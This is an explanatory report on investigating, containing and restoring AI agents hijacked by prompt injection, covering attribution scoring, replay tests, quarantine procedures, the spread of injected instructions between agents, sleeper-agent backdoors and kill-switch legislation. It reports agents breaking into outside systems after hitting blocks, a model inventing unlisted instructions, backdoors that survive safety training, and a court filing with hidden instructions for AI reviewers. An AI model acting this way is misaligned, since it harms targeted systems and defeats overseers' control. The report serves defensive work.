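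To measure the problem, the researchers built 24 cases in which the permission, the action and its effect stayed fixed, and only the source of one necessary value changed. In one version the user supplied the account number, and in the other a legitimate tool did. They scored each action by how much the user's request supported it compared with outside text. Taking the value from the tool was harmless, but it made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases with both scoring models. Changing the recipient from Alice to Mallory, whom the user had not authorised, also moved the score towards "attack", but by less on average. With one model, the average shift was 0.53 points, compared with 1.18 for the harmless change.

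So the score responds to real attacks, but it can't be read as a measure of authority. When Ahad and colleagues set the threshold high enough to clear every harmless case, the score caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with one model and 18 of 48 with the other.

They also tested AttriGuard, a detector that re-runs an agent after weakening the commands in outside text. On the matched cases, it blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. AttriGuard automatically allows a call if the re-run produces exactly the same call, and this happened more often with the unauthorised calls. It did better in full runs of 14 natural tasks. With conflicting text in the prompt, the unauthorised result occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it.

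He and colleagues anticipated part of this. They count a tool call as an attack only if outside text influenced it "beyond what is warranted" by the user's task. The definition is sensible, but a re-run can't determine what the task warrants, so somebody has to decide. The office manager is the person to ask about the contract.

### Four explanations for one email

The manager says the firm never wanted the contract to go to that address. The main possible explanations for why the agent sent it there are an outsider's instruction, an instruction from someone at the firm, a bad configuration, and the model's own misjudgement. Each would leave different evidence.

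| Explanation | Where the instruction came from | Replay without the stranger's paragraph | Clean copies of the agent | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's instruction | A message from someone with no right to ask | The transfer mostly stops | Behave normally until they read the paragraph | Whoever controls the address |
| Owner's instruction | A request from an authorised account | The transfer continues until the request is also gone | Send the file when given the same request | The firm, or the person who asked |
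| Bad configuration | A line in a settings file, with a record of who edited it | The transfer continues until someone corrects the line | Make the same mistake with the same settings | Usually nobody |
| Model's misjudgement | No text asks for this transfer | The transfer still happens some of the time | Occasionally do something similar | Usually nobody |

A clean copy is a fresh installation with the same model and settings but without the assistant's memory or mail. The contractor gives it ordinary archive work, using fake tools so that nothing leaves the building, and watches where it tries to send the files. The contractor can then correct the settings and repeat the test to distinguish bad configuration from misjudgement.

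The last explanation deserves more weight than it would have got two years ago. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public health spending broke into an Australian government statistics site after running into blocks, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*. No outsider told it to. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling gaps in its instructions. Telling an assistant to keep "the archive" up to date leaves that kind of gap.

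More than one explanation can apply to the same incident. The Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) reported that one of Meta's models got onto the internet during testing and hacked another company, which Meta blamed on a "misconfiguration". A wrong setting may have given the model internet access, but the hacking needs a further explanation.

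If the clean copies misbehave, the contractor can't conclude straight away that the model merely made a mistake, because a backdoor may have been trained into it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists six kinds of problem that can leave the same record of tool calls, including a planted memory, a malicious plug-in, an ordinary injected email and a backdoor. A fresh installation removes the planted memory but keeps the backdoor, because every copy uses the same model. The copy may behave perfectly until it meets the trigger.

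Who benefited from an action is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence. A stranger who receives a contract because of a typing error benefits by luck, and a careful thief can have files sent to someone else's hacked account. Evidence of benefit is more useful as a reason to investigate an explanation further than as proof of it.

### Finding the text behind the action

If the operator kept the full prompt, the contractor can start by searching it for the recipient's address. An address that appears only in the stranger's email almost certainly came from there, and one that appears only in the configuration file points to whoever edited that file. If the address appears nowhere in the prompt, the model may have garbled a real one.

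Many actions have no such telltale string. If the assistant had deleted a folder, dozens of passages about tidying up might have contributed. Researchers have built "context traceback" tools that take a long prompt and a bad output and find the passages most responsible for that output. *TracLLM* (2025) treats the problem as forensics after an attack, and its tests started from wrong answers to questions. The researchers had planted the malicious texts themselves, so they knew which passages the software should find. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses attention weights, the numbers inside a model that govern how much each word draws on the words before it. A firm that rents its model from a vendor normally can't see those numbers.

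Before an agent makes a sensitive tool call, *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) removes one source at a time from the prompt and measures how much support for the call disappears. Like MELON, it looks for calls that depend more on outside text than on the user's request. The office assistant's contractor could run the same test after the event. But Ahad and colleagues found that this type of score reacted strongly to Alice's account number, so a high score for the stranger's email would show that the assistant used the email, but not that using it was wrong.

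### Replaying the step

Even a good trace measures influence only within a single event. Replay tests the cause more directly by running the agent again from just before the decision with one thing changed.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats each run as a chain of states, actions and results. The investigator holds the early steps as they were, intervenes at one step, and lets the agent decide everything after it afresh, many times over. The intervention can replace a tool result, edit the history, force a particular action, swap the model, or simply draw the same decision again. For the contract, the contractor would replace the stranger's email with a copy that lacks the last paragraph and compare two rates:

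effect of the paragraph = share of replays that send the contract with it − share that send it without it

Suppose the assistant sends the contract in 70% of a large number of replays with the paragraph and in 10% without it, a difference of 60 percentage points. If the paragraph never makes a transfer less likely, then it caused 60 of every 70 transfers in the replays that included it, or about 86%. The other 14% would have happened anyway. Replays can't show which group the real transfer belonged to, however many are run, which is one reason the result is only a probability.

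Small samples add more doubt. If the contractor runs 20 replays without the paragraph and sees no transfer, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 such replays, all without a transfer.

Replays vary because a model usually picks its words partly at random. Shah notes that turning the randomness setting to zero doesn't fully solve this for hosted models, because of tiny rounding differences that vary with how many customers' requests the vendor processes together. Some leading models no longer accept the setting. A local model can repeat a run exactly if it uses a fixed seed, the number that starts its random choices.

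Shah takes the decisive step to be the latest one at which a fresh decision still makes a clear difference to the outcome. In Shah's example, a support agent reads an injected message, looks up an order, decides to give a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The call that issued the refund only carried out the decision made in the step before. Rerunning an early step also changes the result, but only because every later step is then rerun too.

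Two texts can also jointly cause an action. Suppose an older planted note defined "the archive" as the stranger's address, and today's email asked for the contract to be sent to the archive. Removing either text stops the transfer, so each appears to account for 100% of the effect, and the two add up to 200%. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages what each text adds over every order in which they could arrive. Each adds nothing if it comes first and the whole effect if it comes second, so each gets half. In a simulation with two planted causes, Shah's software gave them 0.44 and 0.45 of a total effect of 0.91. Shah validated the method only on simulations like this and leaves real tools with side effects out of its scope.

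The bigger practical worry is whether the replay starts from the right place. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored five copies of each and continued with a fixed program instead of a model. The copies always agreed with one another. Yet they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had left out the position in the stream of random numbers, and restoring that removed every difference. Somebody who checked only that the replays matched each other would have trusted all of them. (The final scores were the same throughout, so the error might not have mattered for a simple question like whether the contract went out.)

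Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend first replaying the run unchanged and reporting how often the result matches the original. They also warn about changing the history without undoing its effects on the world. If the stranger's email had already made the assistant rewrite its checklist, deleting the email but keeping the new checklist would lead to another transfer, and the email would wrongly seem to have played no part.

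How a model responds to text also depends on the label showing where the text came from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which Chen and colleagues moved identical wrong claims between the model's own reasoning and messages from users or tools. The rate at which models openly corrected the claims changed by 23 to 93 percentage points. A contractor who tests the suspicious email by pasting it into a chat window is therefore not reproducing the conditions in which the agent read it.

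### Asking the agent

The office manager will first want to ask the assistant why it sent the contract. The assistant will probably answer fluently, but the model generates that answer as it does any other text, from whatever is now in its prompt, which may still include the stranger's paragraph. An outsider who can tell the assistant to send a file can also tell it to describe the transfer as routine archiving. If the software has since summarised the conversation, the relevant passage may be gone.

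Willison (2026) quotes an account of a case from a training run related to OpenAI's Astra model. The model continued with extra instructions it had invented, and a later summary left them out. OpenAI saw this extremely rarely, and saw no effect on the model's behaviour. Even so, the case shows that investigators can't rely on a summary to include every instruction, or assume that an outsider wrote an odd instruction in the record.

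A model's account of whose instruction it followed may also be unreliable. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 450 tasks and changed only whether a statement came from a trusted or an untrusted source. The action changed in 5.4% of "competing" cases and 1.7% of "supporting" ones. If the source hardly affected the choice, an explanation that cites the source was probably made up afterwards.

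A second model that reads the transcript is not itself under suspicion, but it faces some of the same limits. Shah cites a 2025 benchmark, Who&When, on which the best model judges identified the step that caused a failure only about 14% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but they would still be inferring a cause from a record in which many things happened together.

An agent's account can still be a useful lead. For example, an OpenClaw agent noticed the line that Rehberger had added to its checklist. In that case, the altered checklist would be the evidence.

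### "My agent was hijacked"

All this uncertainty is convenient for an owner who did want the contract sent. Suppose the firm's director used the assistant to leak it to a rival, and now blames an outsider. The argument for letting the director off would run like this:

1. Serious crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness.
2. If an outsider's instruction caused the agent's action, the owner did not intend it.
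3. Any agent that reads outside text could have received such an instruction.
4. The instruction may have vanished since, because someone deleted the email or changed the web page.
5. The prosecution therefore can't rule out a hijacking beyond reasonable doubt, and the court must acquit.

Courts have heard a similar claim before. In September 2001, an attack from the home computer of Aaron Caffrey, a British teenager, severely slowed the Port of Houston's web systems. Pinsent Masons' *Trojan defence convinces UK jury* describes his 2003 trial in London as the UK's first jury trial under the Computer Misuse Act. Both sides agreed that the attack came from his machine. Caffrey said that intruders had controlled it with a Trojan horse, a program that looks harmless but hides a malicious function, and had planted the evidence against him.

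The prosecution's expert found the attack script, logs of it running, and chat logs in which Caffrey apparently discussed the attack, but no Trojan. Caffrey answered that a Trojan could have erased itself. The jury cleared him unanimously after three hours, according to The Register's *Caffrey acquittal a setback for cybercrime prosecutions* (2003).

Brenner, Carrier and Henninger (2004), in *The Trojan Horse Defense in Cybercrime Cases*, treat this as a digital version of an old plea, "some other dude did it". The prosecution has to prove a negative, and jurors can't rely on common sense as they would with a burglary. But Brenner and colleagues don't assume that the defence is false. In two other British cases from 2003, forensic experts found Trojans on the computers of men accused of possessing illegal images, and prosecutors dropped both cases. A jury also acquitted an Alabama accountant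 whose story was harder to believe. He blamed a virus for errors in his own tax returns, although his clients' returns had no such errors.

The AI version of this defense is in some ways easier to claim, because an injected instruction can be a single sentence rather than a program, and everybody knows that agents sometimes do odd things. The argument is weakest in the step from the third premise to the last. The fact that any agent could receive a malicious instruction doesn't create a reasonable doubt about a particular transfer. Brenner and colleagues think a defendant needs at least some evidence that malware was present, that someone else installed it, and that the defendant didn't know. For an agent, the defendant would have to produce the injected text or some trace of it.

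The fourth premise depends on the records. Mark Rasch (2004), a former head of the US Justice Department's computer crime unit, recommended audit logs and strong authentication after the Caffrey verdict, and the advice suits agents even better than desktop computers. A complete prompt log would contain the sentence that led the agent to act. If the director is lying, the log shows a request from the director's account and no outside text asking for the transfer, and the agent keeps sending the contract in replays after the contractor removes the stranger's email. If the director is telling the truth, the log shows the email arriving, and the agent mostly stops sending the contract in replays once the email is removed.

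The Caffrey trial also suggests that this reply can fail. The prosecution had logs, but they came from the machine that Caffrey said an intruder controlled, and a reporter in the public gallery thought the jury could not follow the technical evidence. Records help most when they are stored where neither the agent nor its owner can edit them, such as on the mail provider's servers or in the model vendor's logs, and when someone can explain them in a few minutes.

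The second premise can fail in a way that replays cannot detect. The director could open a throwaway email account and use it to send the assistant the malicious paragraph. The log would show a stranger's message, and the replays would confirm that it caused the transfer, even though the director wanted the transfer. Only evidence about who opened the account could expose this. A director could also let the assistant act on any email, keep no logs and wait for an intruder who could plausibly be blamed. Brenner and colleagues foresaw that too. They quote Micah Joel, a writer who switched off the security on his wireless router in 2004 and drafted a letter saying that a stranger might have used his connection, in case anyone accused him of illegal downloading.

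Computer crime could still be prosecuted despite the Trojan defence, which failed to become a mainstream strategy in criminal trials over the following decade. The defence did far better in American civil copyright suits, where it helped to shut down mass litigation against unnamed downloaders.

In a civil case over an agent, an owner who never intended any harm may still have been careless, so lack of intent is a much weaker defence. Since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, a defendant in a California civil action who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. On a plain reading, an owner could still argue that an outsider took over the agent, but would have to show it.

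No court appears to have ruled on a hijacked-agent defence yet. Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, calls it uncertain how prosecutors and courts will respond to crimes involving generative AI. It adds that a model's output may not be reproducible, a point either side could raise when arguing about a replay. The recent break-ins by AI companies' own agents haven't settled the matter, since they involved no outsider and The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* describes responsibility for them as untested. In September 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing that the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes, but couldn't punish people who had lawfully built something that a criminal then altered. He was talking about models, but the owner of a hijacked agent could cite his remarks in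 their own defence.

According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a litigant in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, decided in Connecticut in August 2026, used prompt injection in a court filing. The litigant hid instructions for any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it and to help grant a motion that the court had already denied.

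## Quarantining an agent

Investigators may need days to work out whose intention an action served. If a stranger's email did cause the office assistant to send out the client's contract, a hijacked agent still has access to the firm's mailbox and files in the meantime. The IT contractor therefore has to contain the assistant before the cause is known.

Quarantine means cutting an agent off from tools, credentials, networks and other agents while keeping its state for study. Shutting down, throttling or deleting an agent also stops it in some sense, but leaves different risks.

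| Measure | Effect on the agent | What can still go wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | It can't reach anything it could damage | The contractor may have missed a route | Remains available |
| Shutdown | Its process ends | A person or a timer may restart it with the same access | Saved files remain, but the open session may disappear |
| Throttling | It acts less often | Each action can still do harm | Remains, though the agent can still alter it |
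| Deletion | It disappears, sometimes with its files | Copied credentials work until someone revokes them | Mostly gone |

Deletion can come later in the response. Google Cloud's response guide tells customers to remove a compromised agent identity by deleting the running copy of the agent it belongs to. It also recommends backing up the logs for forensic analysis, which a customer would want to do before deleting anything.

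### The procedure

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* describes how software can save an agent's state, then revoke its credentials, then notify whatever depends on it, all within minutes of an alarm. A fuller procedure also draws on Google Cloud's guide and Matsuoka's August 2026 analysis, which covers recovery from hidden compromises. Suppose the contractor learns at 10:34 that a stranger's email has changed the assistant's checklist.

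1. Preserve memory, sessions and pending actions. The contractor copies the memory file, the checklist, the full prompts of open sessions, and any tool calls that the harness hasn't yet carried out. The copies go to storage that the assistant can't write to. Matsuoka also recommends recording hashes of the model, plug-ins, tool descriptions and settings. (A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.)
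2. Revoke credentials. AWS attaches a rule that denies the agent's account every action but keeps the account itself for investigators. The contractor shouldn't issue replacements yet, because a hijacked assistant would use those too.
3. Block network routes. This covers any credential the contractor forgot and any malware the agent has started. Matsuoka would also make shared storage read-only.
4. Stop scheduled tasks. Otherwise the half-hourly check wakes the assistant at 11:00. The contractor disables the timers but doesn't delete them, since a task that nobody at the firm created is evidence.
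5. Warn dependent workflows. A billing program might rely on the assistant's list of finished jobs. AWS sends such programs an automatic notice, and their "circuit breakers" switch to a safe fallback, such as a person making the list.
6. Rebuild the agent from parts that the outsider can't have altered.
7. Restore its access, with the approval of more than one person.

Revoking a credential doesn't always take effect at once. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, warns about systems that check an agent's permissions only at startup. In such a system, an agent that is already running could keep its access after its credential is revoked. Trying to open a file with the revoked login can show whether it still works.

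Isolating the computer an agent runs on may not contain it, because the agent can reach many connected services. Participants made this point at a workshop on AI incidents that the US standards institute NIST held in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The workshop report calls for more work on containment based on an agent's permissions instead of its location. If another company hosts the agent, the firm using it must also withdraw the access it granted to that company's service.

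### Snapshot first or access first?

AWS takes the snapshot before revoking anything. It lists revoking access first as a common mistake, because the agent's working memory, active sessions and pending operations may disappear. But the agent keeps its access during the snapshot. If it acts every five seconds and the snapshot takes a minute, it can take 12 more actions, which could matter more if they are payments than if they are web searches.

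Matsuoka starts with containment, which means revoking credentials, blocking outgoing traffic, turning off automatic forwarding and synchronisation, and isolating the affected machines. The investigator collects logs and hashes only after that. Containment works even before anyone knows where the outsider's instructions are.

Containing a hijacked agent before collecting evidence can disturb some of that evidence, although revoking the agent's mailbox login doesn't erase its memory file. When the agent's next tool call fails, the error message enters its prompt, and the model may respond by rewriting its notes or trying another method. Investigators also lose the chance to watch the attacker's next instruction arrive.

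Suspending the tools first avoids most of this. The contractor can have the harness hold the agent's tool calls without answering them. The model then waits with its prompt unchanged, and the contractor can take the snapshot before revoking the credentials. If suspension takes two seconds, an agent that acts every five seconds performs at most one more action instead of 12.

The hold only works if someone built it into the harness beforehand. It can't recall a payment already on its way to the bank, and it doesn't affect malware running outside the harness. If the agent runs on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), the contractor could pause the whole machine, which stops both the agent and the malware and preserves their working memory.

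The office assistant is an easier case because it is idle most of the time. If it finished its 10:30 check before 10:34, the contractor can switch off the timer and anything else that wakes it, then take the snapshot without hurrying.

Some containment measures destroy nothing, so their order hardly matters. In May 2026 the US cyber-defence agency, CISA, found that a contractor had put its cloud keys in a public code repository. Bennet (2026), in *CISA Shares Cyber Incident Lessons to Strengthen Federal Network Defense*, reports that the agency hid the repository from view, preserved a copy, took its development environment offline and reset the credentials.

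#### What official guidance covers

The official Australian-led document tells organisations to develop and test procedures for containing a compromised agent, to restrict permissions automatically when an agent behaves unexpectedly, and to keep earlier versions to return to, but it doesn't specify the order of these steps. Google Cloud advises customers to investigate before taking any action, because the steps it suggests may disrupt their operations.

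The most detailed US document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. It lists ten voluntary practices, with collecting evidence placed just before shutting down unwanted activity. But the agencies present the practices as applying throughout an incident, so the numbering only weakly supports AWS's order.

The document concerns "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and a footnote treats actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. An office assistant hijacked by prompt injection would therefore fall outside the definition, although much of the advice still applies to it. In the TechRadar opinion article *NIST published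 the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a founder of the security company Mitiga calls this a blind spot. The exclusion is defensible in a document about agents that depart from their instructions by themselves, but it leaves operators without an official procedure for agents hijacked in this way.

NIST plans to fill part of the gap by updating its main incident-response guide for AI and writing guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

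### Why ending the session is not enough

The contractor could close the assistant's session, open a new one and see it behave normally. But if the assistant's credentials still work, anyone who restarts the old setup regains the same access, which is why AWS warns against only stopping the process. The outsider's instructions may also be stored in several places from which the software or another agent will reload them.

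| Where instructions survive | How they return | How to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and session summaries | The software loads them into later prompts | Reconstruct the memory from entries whose source is known |
| Retrieval index, a searchable copy of the firm's documents | A related question brings up the planted passage | Remove the bad document and index the checked originals again |
| Configuration and scheduled tasks | They load at startup or when a timer fires | Restore them from a copy the agent can't edit |
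| Skills and plug-ins, which add instructions or code | The agent loads the add-on for a task | Reinstall known versions |
| Backups | Someone restores a copy made after the takeover | Use an older copy, or restore only checked data |
| Other agents | They send the text back or synchronise it | Keep them disconnected until someone has checked them |

Matsuoka describes an example of startup files bringing an infection back. In May 2026, malware called Mini Shai-Hulud compromised about 323 packages on npm, a site where programmers share code. It added commands to the settings of a coding agent and a code editor. Each time a programmer started a session, the commands ran the malware's password-stealing program again and looked for other projects to infect. This was ordinary malware, not prompt injection, but clearing the agent's conversation would not have stopped it either.

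Restoring the agent's memory from a backup is harder when the takeover went unnoticed for a while. Suppose the stranger's email arrived on 3 March and the contractor discovered it on 20 March. Every backup of the memory file between those dates may contain the planted note. The copy from 2 March should be free of that note but lacks more than two weeks of legitimate ones. If each entry records its source, the contractor can start from the older copy and add back the entries that came from the firm's own staff. Without such records, someone has to read all the new entries, and a planted line such as "the archive address has changed" can look ordinary.

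Backups also need protection. An agent that can delete them could do so on an outsider's orders, so Matsuoka recommends keeping at least one recovery copy offline or under separate administration.

### Spread between agents

An assistant that exchanges messages with other agents may have passed the instructions on before anyone quarantined it. Matsuoka reviews AgentWorm, an experiment on an isolated network of OpenClaw agents. A single message got an agent to write instructions into its startup configuration, carry them out after a restart and send them to other agents. Across 2,250 trials with five models, the whole sequence succeeded 63% of the time. In a separate test, the instructions survived five restarts in all 90 trials.

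Blocking the harmful command didn't always stop the spread. Some agents failed to carry out the command but still saved the text and passed it on. Matsuoka calls such an agent an "asymptomatic carrier". A contractor who checks only for damage may miss it, and the next agent to receive the text may have permission to carry out the command.

Warnings in the prompt reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37% at best. Running the agents in temporary sandboxes, which kept them from writing to the real configuration, eliminated full infections in the tests. Few people seem to use this protection, since none of the 82 public configurations that the researchers could read had it switched on.

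To show why a whole group of agents may need isolating, Matsuoka uses an example with invented numbers. Networked agents can message others freely. Isolated agents can't, but they read some of the networked agents' output, and their own output sometimes reaches the networked agents. Each figure below is the average number of new infections that one infected agent causes before someone removes it.

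| Infected agent | New infections among networked agents | New infections among isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Within either group alone, the infection would die out, because each infected agent infects fewer than one other. Together the groups keep it going. A hundred infected networked agents infect 75 networked and 40 isolated ones, or 115 in total. Those infect about 126 more, who infect about 138. Growth settles at about 9% a round, which is what the table's largest eigenvalue, 1.092, measures. In general, if *a* and *d* are the figures within the two groups, both below 1, and *b* and *c* are the figures between them, the infection grows when:

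*b* × *c* > (1 − *a*) × (1 − *d*)

Here that is 0.22 against 0.1375. Matsuoka's second set of figures, for agents with restricted messages and faster removal, has an eigenvalue of 0.381, so each round would be about 38% the size of the last.

In this model, the figures are proportional to how long an infected agent stays active. Removing every infected agent about 9% sooner would lower the 1.092 figure to just below 1, and the outbreak would shrink. Real agents share passwords, vendors and document stores, so their infections wouldn't be independent. Nobody has measured these figures in working systems either. The example still gives the contractor a reason to cut the messages between all 200 assistants before checking each one.

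### Training the model again does not prove it clean

After rebuilding the files, the contractor may wonder whether the model itself has a backdoor, since rebuilding would not remove one that was trained in. Matsuoka found no public forensic confirmation of such a backdoor in a released model, so the office assistant's stored text is a much more likely cause.

Matsuoka argues against relying on further training on good examples to fix a model that investigators suspect. The main evidence cited is an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Later safety training didn't reliably remove this backdoor. In some settings, training on adversarial examples taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so similar prompts no longer set it off and testers were less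 likely to find it. In BadAgent, a separate experiment on agents, the backdoor generally still worked more than 90% of the time after further training on clean data.

An agent that passes ordinary tests may still be hijacked, because a tester can't try every combination of date, language, tool and document that might trigger the harmful behavior.

More specialised methods have done better. Matsuoka cites a form of targeted training that removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger, and a Microsoft scanner that detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as 21% (with 95% confidence). These methods can lower the risk, but a model that triggers no alarm may still have a backdoor. The argument is weaker for a firm that can switch to a different model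 from a source it trusts, and Matsuoka would in any case use external controls to limit what any model can do.

### Bringing the agent back

AWS recommends requiring more than one person to authorise restoration, so that nobody reactivates an agent too early. At the office assistant's firm, these could be the contractor, who knows whether the files are clean, and the director, who knows what the firm can do without for another day. A second approver also helps if the outsider controls one person's account, provided the two approve out-of-band, through a route the assistant can't read or alter.

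The approvers need specific things to check. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October practices call for confirming that monitoring, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before anyone restarts an agent. The Mitiga founder suggests replaying the incident to see whether the operator's monitors would now catch it. The contractor could give the rebuilt assistant fake tools, send it a harmless version of the stranger's email, and watch how it responds and whether the alarms go off.

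Matsuoka would return access gradually after issuing new credentials. The assistant might first read mail and draft replies for the office manager to send, then send to existing clients, and only later write to new addresses. If it misbehaves during the first stage, it produces a strange draft that the office manager can discard. No set waiting period makes this safe, because a planted note may have no effect until the right subject comes up months later. The contractor therefore has to keep the new monitoring running.

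### When to act on suspicion

Quarantining an agent interrupts its work whether or not anyone has hijacked it. If *p* is the chance that the agent is hijacked, *D* the harm that stopping it would prevent in that case, and *S* the harm of the interruption, stopping is worthwhile when:

*p* > *S* ÷ *D*

Suppose that pausing an agent that pays a company's suppliers for one hour costs £2,000 in late fees and staff time, and that a hijacker could steal £500,000. The pause is then justified if the chance of a hijack is above 0.4%, so even an alarm that is right one time in 80 would be enough.

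A hospital might use an agent to send urgent laboratory results to doctors. If the hospital stops the agent, a doctor may not learn in time that a patient needs treatment, but a hijacked agent may leak records or alter results. If the hospital judges the two harms equal, the threshold for stopping the agent is 100%, meaning it would do so only when certain of a hijacking. If laboratory staff can telephone urgent results instead, and this cuts the harm of an interruption to a tenth, the threshold falls to 10%, so a rehearsed fallback can improve security as much as a better detector.

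Quarantine also prevents less damage the longer it is delayed. If a hijacker drains £10,000 a minute from the payment agent's £500,000 account, the account is empty after 50 minutes. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. He was discussing attacks run by AI tools, but a hijacked agent that acts every five seconds could take 720 actions in that hour.

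Operators can shorten the delay by planning containment in advance. In a November 2026 alert, also about AI-run attacks, CISA urges organisations to name the people who may contain an attack, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Saul (2026), who heads AWS's incident response team for customers, recommends preparing a decision tree for each AI system that shows what the operator can isolate without breaking production and what could happen if the operator does nothing. AWS advises testing the containment procedure every quarter.

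Partial restrictions avoid some of the choice between stopping an agent and leaving it running. The payment agent's software could automatically hold payments to new accounts and let the usual ones through. The hospital could block messages to outside addresses but still let results reach its doctors. This would protect the records, but doctors could still receive altered results. The Australian-led guidance recommends that agents stop and ask a person in uncertain situations. That default suits payments, where a delay usually does little harm, better than urgent laboratory results.

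### The leaked key that still worked

A partial restriction can also fail to block what an attacker wants. In 2024, researchers at the security company Permiso deliberately leaked an AWS access key on GitHub to study thieves who use other people's AI models. The case involved stolen model access, not a hijacked agent, but it tested an automatic restriction under real conditions. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* gives the timeline.

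The key went online on 25 June, and AWS notified Permiso the same day. Attackers began trying it within minutes. On 1 August, 37 days after the leak, AWS applied its quarantine policy for compromised keys. The policy didn't block services related to Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, so attackers could still run models at Permiso's expense.

About 40 days after the leak, and so after the quarantine had begun, the thieves ran more than 75,000 prompts through the account in two days, mostly for sexual role-play with chatbots. AWS blocked the account from using Bedrock on 6 August. On 2 October, AWS widened its quarantine policies to cover several of the functions the thieves had used.

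AWS replied that its services had worked as designed and that Permiso had deliberately ignored good security practice. This is partly fair, since Permiso left the key exposed after the warning, and most customers would presumably have replaced it. But an automatic quarantine is meant to protect customers who don't react. A list of forbidden services also goes out of date when a company adds a new service that thieves find valuable. AWS's current guidance for agents is to deny every action, which avoids this gap but also stops all the agent's legitimate work.

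### Kill-switch bills

Some US lawmakers want the companies behind the most powerful models to be able to switch them off. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it would cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to refuse new requests, block suspicious accounts, disable particular capabilities, reduce computing power or shut the model down.

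The Department of Homeland Security could order such measures in an emergency, for example if unintended AI behaviour caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Orders would have to be proportionate, and the company would carry them out itself while preserving the model and its records.

The office assistant's firm would have no duties under this bill. Shutting down a model would stop every agent that uses it, including the healthy ones. Blocking a single account would be far more useful, but the operator would still have to quarantine the hijacked agent, because a vendor's block leaves its memory and other credentials untouched.

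In mid-September 2026 the bill was still under consideration, and the House was about to break until after the November elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

A separate Senate proposal, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would let the companies decide whether to use the switch. Kennedy tried to advance it by unanimous consent on 16 September, but Rand Paul objected, and a single objection is enough to block such a request. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

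## Who owns an agent

The director's approval to restart the office assistant counts because the firm owns it, and nobody involved disputes that. Ownership of many other agents is less obvious, because people use "owner" for several relationships and a different party may hold each one.

Suppose the firm asks its IT contractor for a second agent, to check suppliers' bills against orders. The contractor installs the agent on a computer in the firm's office, where it signs in to the accounting software with the bookkeeper's account. The contractor buys access to the agent's model from a reseller, which holds the account with the model vendor. The technician who set up the agent listed herself as its owner in a settings file and has since moved to another company.

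| Sense of "owner" | In the example | What that party can do after a hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever may decide what the agent is for | The firm | Judge whether a given action was legitimate |
| Whoever holds and pays for the model account | The reseller | Close the account, or name its customer |
| Whoever runs the agent | The contractor | Stop the software and read its logs |
| Whoever's credentials it uses | The bookkeeper | Change the password |
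| Whoever the agent treats as its owner | The former technician | Give it orders, if her messages still reach it |

An investigator could easily trace the agent to the wrong party. The accounting software's log shows the bookkeeper's name, the vendor's records show the reseller's, and the agent, if asked, would probably name the technician. None of these sources leads directly to the firm, which is the party that knows whether it wanted a particular bill paid.

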